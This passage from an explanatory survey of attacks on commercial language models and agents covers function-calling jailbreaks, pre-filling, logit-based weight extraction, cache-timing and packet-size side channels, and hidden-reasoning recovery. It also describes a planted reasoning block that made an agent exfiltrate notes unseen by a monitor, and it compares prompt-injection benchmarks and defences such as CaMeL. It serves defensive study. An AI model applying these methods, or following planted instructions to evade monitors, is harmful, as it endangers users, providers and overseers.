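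Their July 2026 study tested an attack through function calling on six commercial models. The attacker was an API customer who could write function schemas and supply earlier messages in the conversation. An attack counted as successful if another language model scored the response at least 60 out of 100 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

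| Model | One call per request | Up to nine calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Max | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 91% |
| Average | 87.5% | 98.3% |

On a second set of 50 requests, the full attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on average. It needed an average of about 1.4 of the nine calls.

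These rates don't prove that function calling is weaker than conversation. In the same comparison, an attack that used only ordinary messages succeeded on 85.5% of the 100 requests, though it needed about 13 calls per request. An older function-calling attack had a success rate of only 5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Isolating the effect of the channel would require sending the same text through both channels, as Sakib and colleagues did with tool results and tool descriptions. The study does show that resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to another. For example, a well-known method that gradually leads a model astray in conversation never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

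The public bears the harm if such an attack yields usable instructions for a crime. Liu and colleagues found that conventional defences gave limited protection, and providers can hardly withdraw function calling, because agents depend on it. The attack therefore probably still works, although the study didn't test the newest models. It doesn't work on a product whose maker fixes the schemas on its own server, where users can't change them.

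Pre-filling acts more directly. A model continues the text it is given, so an opening that already agrees to a request makes a refusal less likely. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a refusal-style opening had the reverse effect. Here too the public bears the harm, but providers have partly blocked this method. In tests from July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and every Gemini model they tried accepted pre-filled answers. Their list includes no GPT model and no later Claude model.

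### Token probabilities

Before writing each token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs reported the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used these probabilities to recover the last layer of commercial models.

That layer performs one multiplication:

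logits = **W** · *g*(*p*)

Here *g*(*p*) is a list of *h* numbers that the model computes from the prompt *p*, and **W** is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model's width, *h*, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, for example, *h* ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each prompt produces 32,000 scores computed from only *h* numbers. Once an attacker has the scores for *h* suitably varied prompts, the scores for any other prompt are a weighted sum of those already collected. The attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting scores until new prompts add no information. The same calculation recovers **W**, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

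The researchers knew of no commercial API that reported all the scores. But OpenAI's returned the top five probabilities and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, so the team could use these features together to work out the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, and did not try.

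This harms the provider, which loses a trade secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other measures, refusing requests that combine the two features, because the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Labunets and colleagues later found a related leak in the training loss that fine-tuning customers receive.

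### Shared caches and response times

Providers save computing time by caching prompts. After a model has processed a long prompt, the provider can keep the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can tell from a fast reply that somebody recently sent a prompt that begins the same way as their own.

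In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 providers shared prompt caches between customers in September and October 2024. They sent random 5,000-token prompts from one account, then used a second account to send prompts with the same first 95%, and compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, one customer's prompts sped up responses to another customer's. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, but only for an embedding model. For the chat models tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation said.

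On most services, tests told cached prompts from new ones with an average precision of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Precision fell to the level of guessing for very short prompts. An attacker could check a guess about a long document but couldn't easily read an unknown one. Gu and colleagues failed to reconstruct prompts token by token, since one wrong token ends the match and every test adds the attacker's own guess to the cache. *CacheProbe* (2026) describes such reconstruction as possible, but Gu and colleagues considered the simulated attacks they knew of unlikely to work against real services. They thought a known template with blanks for personal details might be easier to attack.

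The victim here is another customer. Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak and keeps most of the speed gain, because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical openings. At least five providers made changes after the team contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding cache between customers. But a customer can't assume every service keeps caches separate. *CacheProbe* examined the same question in May 2026 for gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' models.

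### Packet sizes in encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch a user's internet connection may learn what she is asking about without an account and without breaking any encryption. Many services stream their answers, sending tokens as the model produces them. Encryption hides the content of each message but not its length:

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + *C*

*C* is a small constant. The sequence of sizes, and the pauses between messages, form a pattern that varies with the answer.

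In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from this pattern. They recorded the traffic while 28 models answered 100 versions of a question on that topic, up to 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. The best classifier's average precision was above 97% for 17 of the models and lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71.2%.

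Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than on a real network, so the researchers estimated what would happen if only about one in 10,000 were. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and it is a long one. Even with no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions, the true rate could still be two or three per 10,000 conversations, which would outnumber the one real target. However, the attack could also do better than projected, because accuracy improved with more training data and an observer could watch the same person repeatedly.

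The users at risk are those whose traffic someone has a reason to monitor. Microsoft gives the example of oppressive governments looking for conversations about protests, banned material, elections or journalism. The observer could be an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because the remedies worked poorly on it:

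| Remedy | Average precision before | Average precision after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Sending dummy messages between the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most other models. Sending dummy messages keeps the answer arriving quickly but doubles or triples the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add random text, and McDonald and Bar Or judge that this probably makes the attack impractical for now. They are assessing their employer's fix. Their judgement is still plausible, because a classifier that looks accurate on a balanced test can be useless for finding a rare topic.

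OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied, so their services may still have the leak. In *AI chat privacy at risk*, Paganini advises users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose a service that doesn't stream.

Such patterns can also come from speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes an attack that exploits them. Across four versions of the technique, an observer could identify, with 78% to 100% accuracy, which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy with one version fell to 24%, still far above the 2% expected from guessing. The tests used research prototypes and a standard serving program,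 so they don't measure the attack's accuracy against any commercial chatbot.

### Hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide most of the reasoning that their models write before answering, partly so that competitors can't train on it. To avoid storing the reasoning themselves, they return it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next request. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green reported that these blocks also worked outside the conversation that produced them. Panfilov and colleagues then found that the blocks worked across customers' accounts and often with other models from the same provider. In August they reported using this flaw to recover hidden reasoning from all three providers' models.

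They had no copy of the original reasoning to compare with, but the recovered text generally had about as many tokens as the provider had billed for.

Developers often publish records of their agents' sessions without knowing what the blocks contain. The team collected 6,708 of these records from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 pieces of reasoning. These contained 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, and 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. Some of the personal data belonged to fictitious people in benchmark tests, but real users' sessions exposed 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

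Of 704 sensitive items recovered from the hidden reasoning in real users' published sessions, all but 64 also appeared in the visible chat. Those 64 matter most, because users may have deleted them from the text before sharing it, or never typed them if the model drew them from memory. Asking an agent to remove secrets from a session could make the leak worse, because the agent sometimes listed them in its hidden reasoning first.

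The flaw could harm providers and the public as well as other customers. Reasoning is valuable training material for a rival. In an earlier experiment that Panfilov and colleagues cite, a small model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test after training on even an approximate reconstruction of another model's reasoning, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. Recovered reasoning could also contain harmful details that the visible answer left out. An attacker could also plant a block in a shared session to mislead whoever resumed it. In one demonstration, a planted block led Claude Opus 4.7 to upload its research notes to the attacker's server, and the visible conversation contained nothing for a monitor to catch.

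The team says that all the providers acknowledged the report and that the same attacks then stopped working. Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*, an Italian news article, quotes an Anthropic spokesman who said the company was developing short-term measures. He added that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys or taken personal data from Anthropic's systems. Google and OpenAI did not comment. Panfilov told reporters that some reasoning could still be extracted.

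A later paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), supports him. It reports recovering reasoning from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Microsoft's Azure service. The leak had not been fixed when the researchers wrote the paper, and they informed Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft before submitting it.

A provider could close the path by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and giving the customer only a reference number, though this would require more storage and a more complicated API. It could instead tie each block to one user and one conversation, which would stop strangers from reusing it. Neither change would remove the blocks developers have already published. Panfilov and colleagues advise removing the blocks before sharing a session, and anyone who has already shared one would be wise to replace the passwords and keys the agent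 could see.

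## What developers test and report

Outsiders found most of the flaws described so far, but developers also attack their own models before releasing them. They publish the results in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic now test extensively for instructions hidden in tool results, so this attack path is no longer overlooked. Their headline figures give much less information about tool descriptions and stored memory.

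### Which paths have published results

In May 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection and found that no two matched. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in general tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only against known attacks through connectors. Google said that Gemini 3 had become more resistant but gave no figure. Meta had tested its protective software instead of a model. Two of Meta's filters together cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%.

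OpenAI has since widened its tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the company's own indirect injection tests and a Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, tool use and computer use. In the table, "measured" means the developer published a figure covering that path, and "mentioned" means it discussed resistance without giving a figure. The last three columns describe the situation in May 2026.

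| Where the attacker's text appears | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, Llama filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of ordinary tools | Measured | Measured | Mentioned | Measured |
| Code and developer tools | Measured | Measured | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Web pages and computer screens | Measured | Measured | No separate figure | No separate figure |
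| Tool descriptions | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Stored memory | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |

The empty rows matter because an attack that fails on one path can succeed against the same model on another. GPT-5.4, for example, resisted all of Sakib and colleagues' attacks in tool results but often followed the same text in a tool description.

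The table leaves out fine-tuning. The newest model that OpenAI's customers can still fine-tune is GPT-4.1, so a card for a new OpenAI model has little reason to cover it. The table also leaves out xAI, whose cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast date from August and September 2025. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes filtering inputs and adding a fixed reminder of xAI's safety policy to every system prompt in its API.

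Developers also retire tests. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", from the Astra card because nearly all recent models scored close to the maximum. This is reasonable if harder tests replace them. But GPT-5.5 had scored 0.963 on the connectors test, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, and another such decline can't be detected with a test that is no longer run.

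According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), on its newest flagship model, has sections on resistance to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. Google describes its injection testing separately, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. Its researchers generate malicious emails automatically and try each one on many different conversation histories, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had been discussing. Participants in Gray Swan's Arena, by contrast, could read the conversation first.

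### What OpenAI's percentages measure

In August 2026 OpenAI added two figures to the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or the developer.

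Both figures are shares of attack attempts, but the attacks had different aims and took place in different test environments, so the figures don't show that tool results are 75 times as dangerous as a user's messages. Neither figure gives the probability of a breach in a real product, which also depends on how often people attack it and what the agent is allowed to do.

The indirect figure also gives a misleading ranking of OpenAI's own models. In OpenAI's test, Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 versions, was slightly easier to attack than Terra and Luna. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic published for all three on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the order is reversed.

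| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, success per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The difference in the number of attempts could explain some of this, but probably not such a large reversal. A more likely reason is that OpenAI's tests use attacks from the same automated system that helped train the models. The smaller models may have learned to resist that system's attacks without becoming as good at resisting attacks from other sources.

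Astra did much better than Sol on both kinds of test. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol, and 99.99% of direct attacks.

A third OpenAI test, reported among its alignment checks on Astra, also involves planted instructions. An agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board that already contains posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is no better an estimate of the everyday risk than 3.77%. But the prompt injection results alone would have made Sol seem far more reliable than it was on this test.

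### Repeated attempts

On the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. By the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds would then be 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%. Gray Swan's estimate was 20.0%. Other published results fall short of the formula in the same way:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported |
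|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

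The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 results from VentureBeat.

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally risky. Suppose instead that a benchmark has 28 scenarios, that no attack ever works in 22 of them, and that each attempt succeeds 14.5% of the time in the other six. The average success rate for one attempt is still 3.1%. But after 15 attempts the attacker has probably succeeded in most of the six weak scenarios and in none of the others, so the average is about 19%, close to what Gray Swan reported for Sol. Many other distributions would fit too, and extra attempts would also help less if they resembled earlier ones. In either case, the shortfall suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain scenarios.

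This concentration makes an average a poor guide for a particular company. In the invented example, an agent that does one of the six risky tasks has about a 90% chance of being hijacked within 15 attempts, while an agent doing any other task has no chance. A buyer would learn more from the rate for tasks like its own. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in one coding environment, even without safeguards. But in computer use, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

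### Attacks on Claude in a browser

Anthropic's most widely quoted figures come from tests of a browser agent. Anthropic had professional red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) attack Claude Opus 4.8 ten times in each of 129 web environments kept out of its training. With thinking on and no safeguards, 31.5% of the attempts succeeded. With safeguards, the rate was 0.5% with thinking on and zero with thinking off.

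VentureBeat points out that the lower rates apply to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. A company that builds a browser agent on the API gets the model without these safeguards, so the 31.5% rate is more relevant to it.

Without safeguards, 3.7% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93%. With auto mode on, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Auto mode uses a classifier to review actions and also scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model reads it.

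Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. Opus 4.8's attack success rate was already close to zero with safeguards on, so the clear improvement is in how well the model resists attacks without safeguards.

Comparisons with earlier results are harder because the attackers differed. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. That test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The human red-teamers who tested Opus 4.8 were evidently much better at finding attacks that worked, so its fourfold higher rate does not mean Claude became four times as vulnerable. In the human test, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

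### How GPT-Red makes attacks for training

Human testers are good at this work but slow, and they can write far fewer examples than adversarial training requires. In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) announced a white paper on how Google had secured Gemini 2.5, partly by training it against automatically generated attacks. SecurityWeek reported that one automated method, which refines its promising attempts, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

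OpenAI has taken this approach much further. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs after the initial one on text. The training works by self-play:

1. OpenAI sets up a realistic scenario and specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It also specifies what counts as a successful attack.
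2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how a defending model responds and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a genuine failure. The defender earns a reward if it resists and also completes its original task.
4. Both sides learn from the result. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for each model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it would be a powerful tool for criminals.

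Rewarding the defender for completing the task keeps it from simply learning to refuse anything suspicious. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not get worse.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker even outside the scenarios it trained on. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from Gray Swan's Arena and had GPT-Red attack the older GPT-5.1. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human participants. In a more realistic test, OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of Vendy, Andon Labs' AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real Vendy. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had Vendy order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order.

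Training on such attacks makes them less effective. An early version of GPT-Red found a kind of direct attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the reasoning that models write before they answer. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Whether the resistance carries over

OpenAI's 0.05% figure doesn't measure how well such a model resists attacks that GPT-Red would not have written, because GPT-Red produced the attacks used in both training and testing, although the test environments were new. Results on Gray Swan's benchmark, whose attacks come from people, suggest that GPT-5.6 gained little. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Astra, trained on a larger scale with the same approach, later clearly improved on that benchmark.

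OpenAI generated half of Astra's fixed jailbreak test prompts with an attacking model that it had kept out of training. It reports no such split for its prompt injection tests, where one would be just as useful.

An experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology suggests why resistance may not carry over. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), they used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks.

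The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and the sample is small. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

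They think a tool that finds one successful trick tends to reuse it in different words. Thousands of successful attacks may then use only a few techniques, and the model learns to resist only those. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these compared wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The researchers' system, PIPETTE, rewards an attacking model for finding new techniques, then trains the defending model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against two small models trained this way. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. Self-play may also discourage the attacker from repeating itself, since a defender that learns during the contest should come to resist familiar attacks. Gray Swan's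 results for GPT-5.6 suggest that this was not enough on its own.

### One benchmark, several scores

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common standard, but developers have reported scores from different versions of it. Anthropic's comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). OpenAI's comparison used 1,810 attacks from two contests, and Sol scored 27.0%. OpenAI reported 8.5% for Astra on the larger set with safeguards on. This score is not directly comparable with the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5, so the two don't establish that Astra is four times as easy to attack.

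Independent testing on a single version avoids this problem. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that runs its own tests on new models and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models had the best injection results. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

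Google had published no injection rate for Gemini 3, so the lack of a published rate is a poor guide to how well a developer's models resist injection. Resistance also varies widely between models. A business that runs an open-weight model without further protection may have an agent that almost any persistent attacker can hijack.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also works with the companies it ranks, and the Arena paper by Dziemian and colleagues has co-authors employed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 other benchmarks and still came last on this one, which is some evidence of the tracker's independence.

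### What counts as a vulnerability

Developers also learn about flaws from outsiders, whom they may pay through a bug bounty programme. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had run a one-week paid contest for injections against Opus 4.8. It found no injection bounty at the other three companies, although OpenAI had a bounty for biological risks.

A bounty programme's rules determine which reports qualify. OpenAI rejected Wang, Jha and Lin's report on ChatGPT apps because its programme then classed prompt injection as model behaviour. Anthropic likewise told Johann Rehberger that auto mode had worked as designed when his files caused Claude Code to run hostile code. Yet Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, which began with a prompt injection, and the flaw was listed in the public record of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also fixed the two recorded flaws that Check Point found in Claude Code's permission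 checks.

In these cases, the companies were more willing to recognise a vulnerability when they could point to a fault in ordinary software. This is partly reasonable, because engineers can fix a permission check and confirm that it works, but they can't patch a model to resist every prompt injection. A programme that paid for every successful injection might also receive thousands of rewordings of the same attack.

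The distinction between model behaviour and product design works badly when a flaw depends on both. The ChatGPT flaw required the model to follow a posted message, but it also required OpenAI to let one app post messages that affected how the model used another. OpenAI could have changed that function without retraining the model. By treating the report as a matter of model behaviour, OpenAI gave researchers less reason to look for similar design flaws.

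### Whether browser injection is nearly solved

The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. The evidence for this view is that, under demanding test conditions, the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's browser agent without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.7% within a few months. The safeguards stopped the remaining attacks in the test. OpenAI and Google have also made large gains.

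In a public challenge, about 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of an OpenClaw agent, which gives the same impression. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that the organiser, Fernando Irarrázaval, had given the agent a short list of rules against revealing credentials, running code or changing its own files in response to an email. The attempts cost him $500 in model fees, and Google suspended his account for receiving too much mail.

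The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that attackers hijacked in 17.8% of single attempts when it was using a computer. The two results are compatible if risk varies greatly between scenarios. Irarrázaval's challenge tested one task, one channel and one kind of theft, which his rules specifically prohibited. The six thousand failed attacks are strong evidence about that set-up but weak evidence about an agent that browses the web while logged in to its owner's accounts.

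Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against any product in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attacks don't mean a more sophisticated attacker would fail too. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated and now use long passages that look like code, which models mistake for real instructions.

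Schneier considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. One of his readers objected that the paper he linked to was about jailbreaks, and that a model built differently might not have to read trusted and untrusted text as a single stream. This objection does not affect David C's point that today's models have no built-in separation between instructions and data.

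The disagreement is partly about what "solved" means. An attack success rate near zero on a fixed set of scenarios would be a good reason to choose one model over another, but not to give that model unrestricted access to a bank account, since an attacker can look for a scenario the test left out. Rehberger's attack on Opus 5 in auto mode used such a scenario, and it worked without the model following any planted instructions.

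## Designs that limit what a hijacked model can do

A company can't count on its model to refuse every planted instruction. The company can add a filter that looks for malicious text, or it can limit what the agent can do once the model has been fooled. A filter is easier to add, but attackers can study it and adapt.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues let their attackers see how each defence responded and revise their text. The attackers included automated systems and more than 500 people who took part in a contest.

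| Defence | What it does | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt designed to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
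| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching before the attackers adapted. The attackers could revise their text many times for each scenario, so the rates in the table are closer to rates per scenario than per attempt. The rates can't be used to rank the defences because the researchers tested each one with a different set-up. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated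 search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every scenario.

Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers had ample computing power, and their automated search received each filter's confidence score. Five of the 14 researchers had worked on CaMeL, a rival to the defences they broke, though the team checked the successful attacks by hand. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

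### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted material. CaMeL doesn't try to recognise malicious text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) discusses an example from the CaMeL paper in which a user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that his email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

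1. A privileged model reads the request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable, without showing their contents to the privileged model.
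3. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the document's name. It has no tools, and the program can require its answer to have a certain format, such as that of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so its label records that.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that allows or denies the call after checking these labels. If the recipient isn't someone the user already trusts, the system can ask her to approve the message.

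If an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, the instruction has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't send anything. But the attacker could also replace Bob's address with their own. Willison's original design would then have sent the document to the attacker, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL's policy flags the unfamiliar address, but the user has to decide whether Bob has a new account or an attacker has changed the notes.

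### Security and completed tasks

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. The last column counts only the attack runs that finished.

| Model | CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
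| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Planning in advance stopped nearly all the attacks even without policies. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's request, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary. Adding the policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but the agent completed little more than half as many tasks as it did without them. With only sixteen tasks, the size of this drop is uncertain, and the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 20 percentage points either way. But the drop was about the same for both models, and in another study that Garby and colleagues cite, CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies on.

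Two of the successful attacks involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call any of several tools, depending on what the file said. Without policies, this let whoever had written the file choose the action.

Less capable models have trouble writing the programs at all. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared five defences on 15 open-weight models, most with 12 billion parameters or fewer. In four of the defences, the agent's own model writes the rules or program that the software then enforces. In CapLite, their own design, the model proposes actions but ordinary code decides which to allow. The table shows how many times AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 13,935 scenarios.

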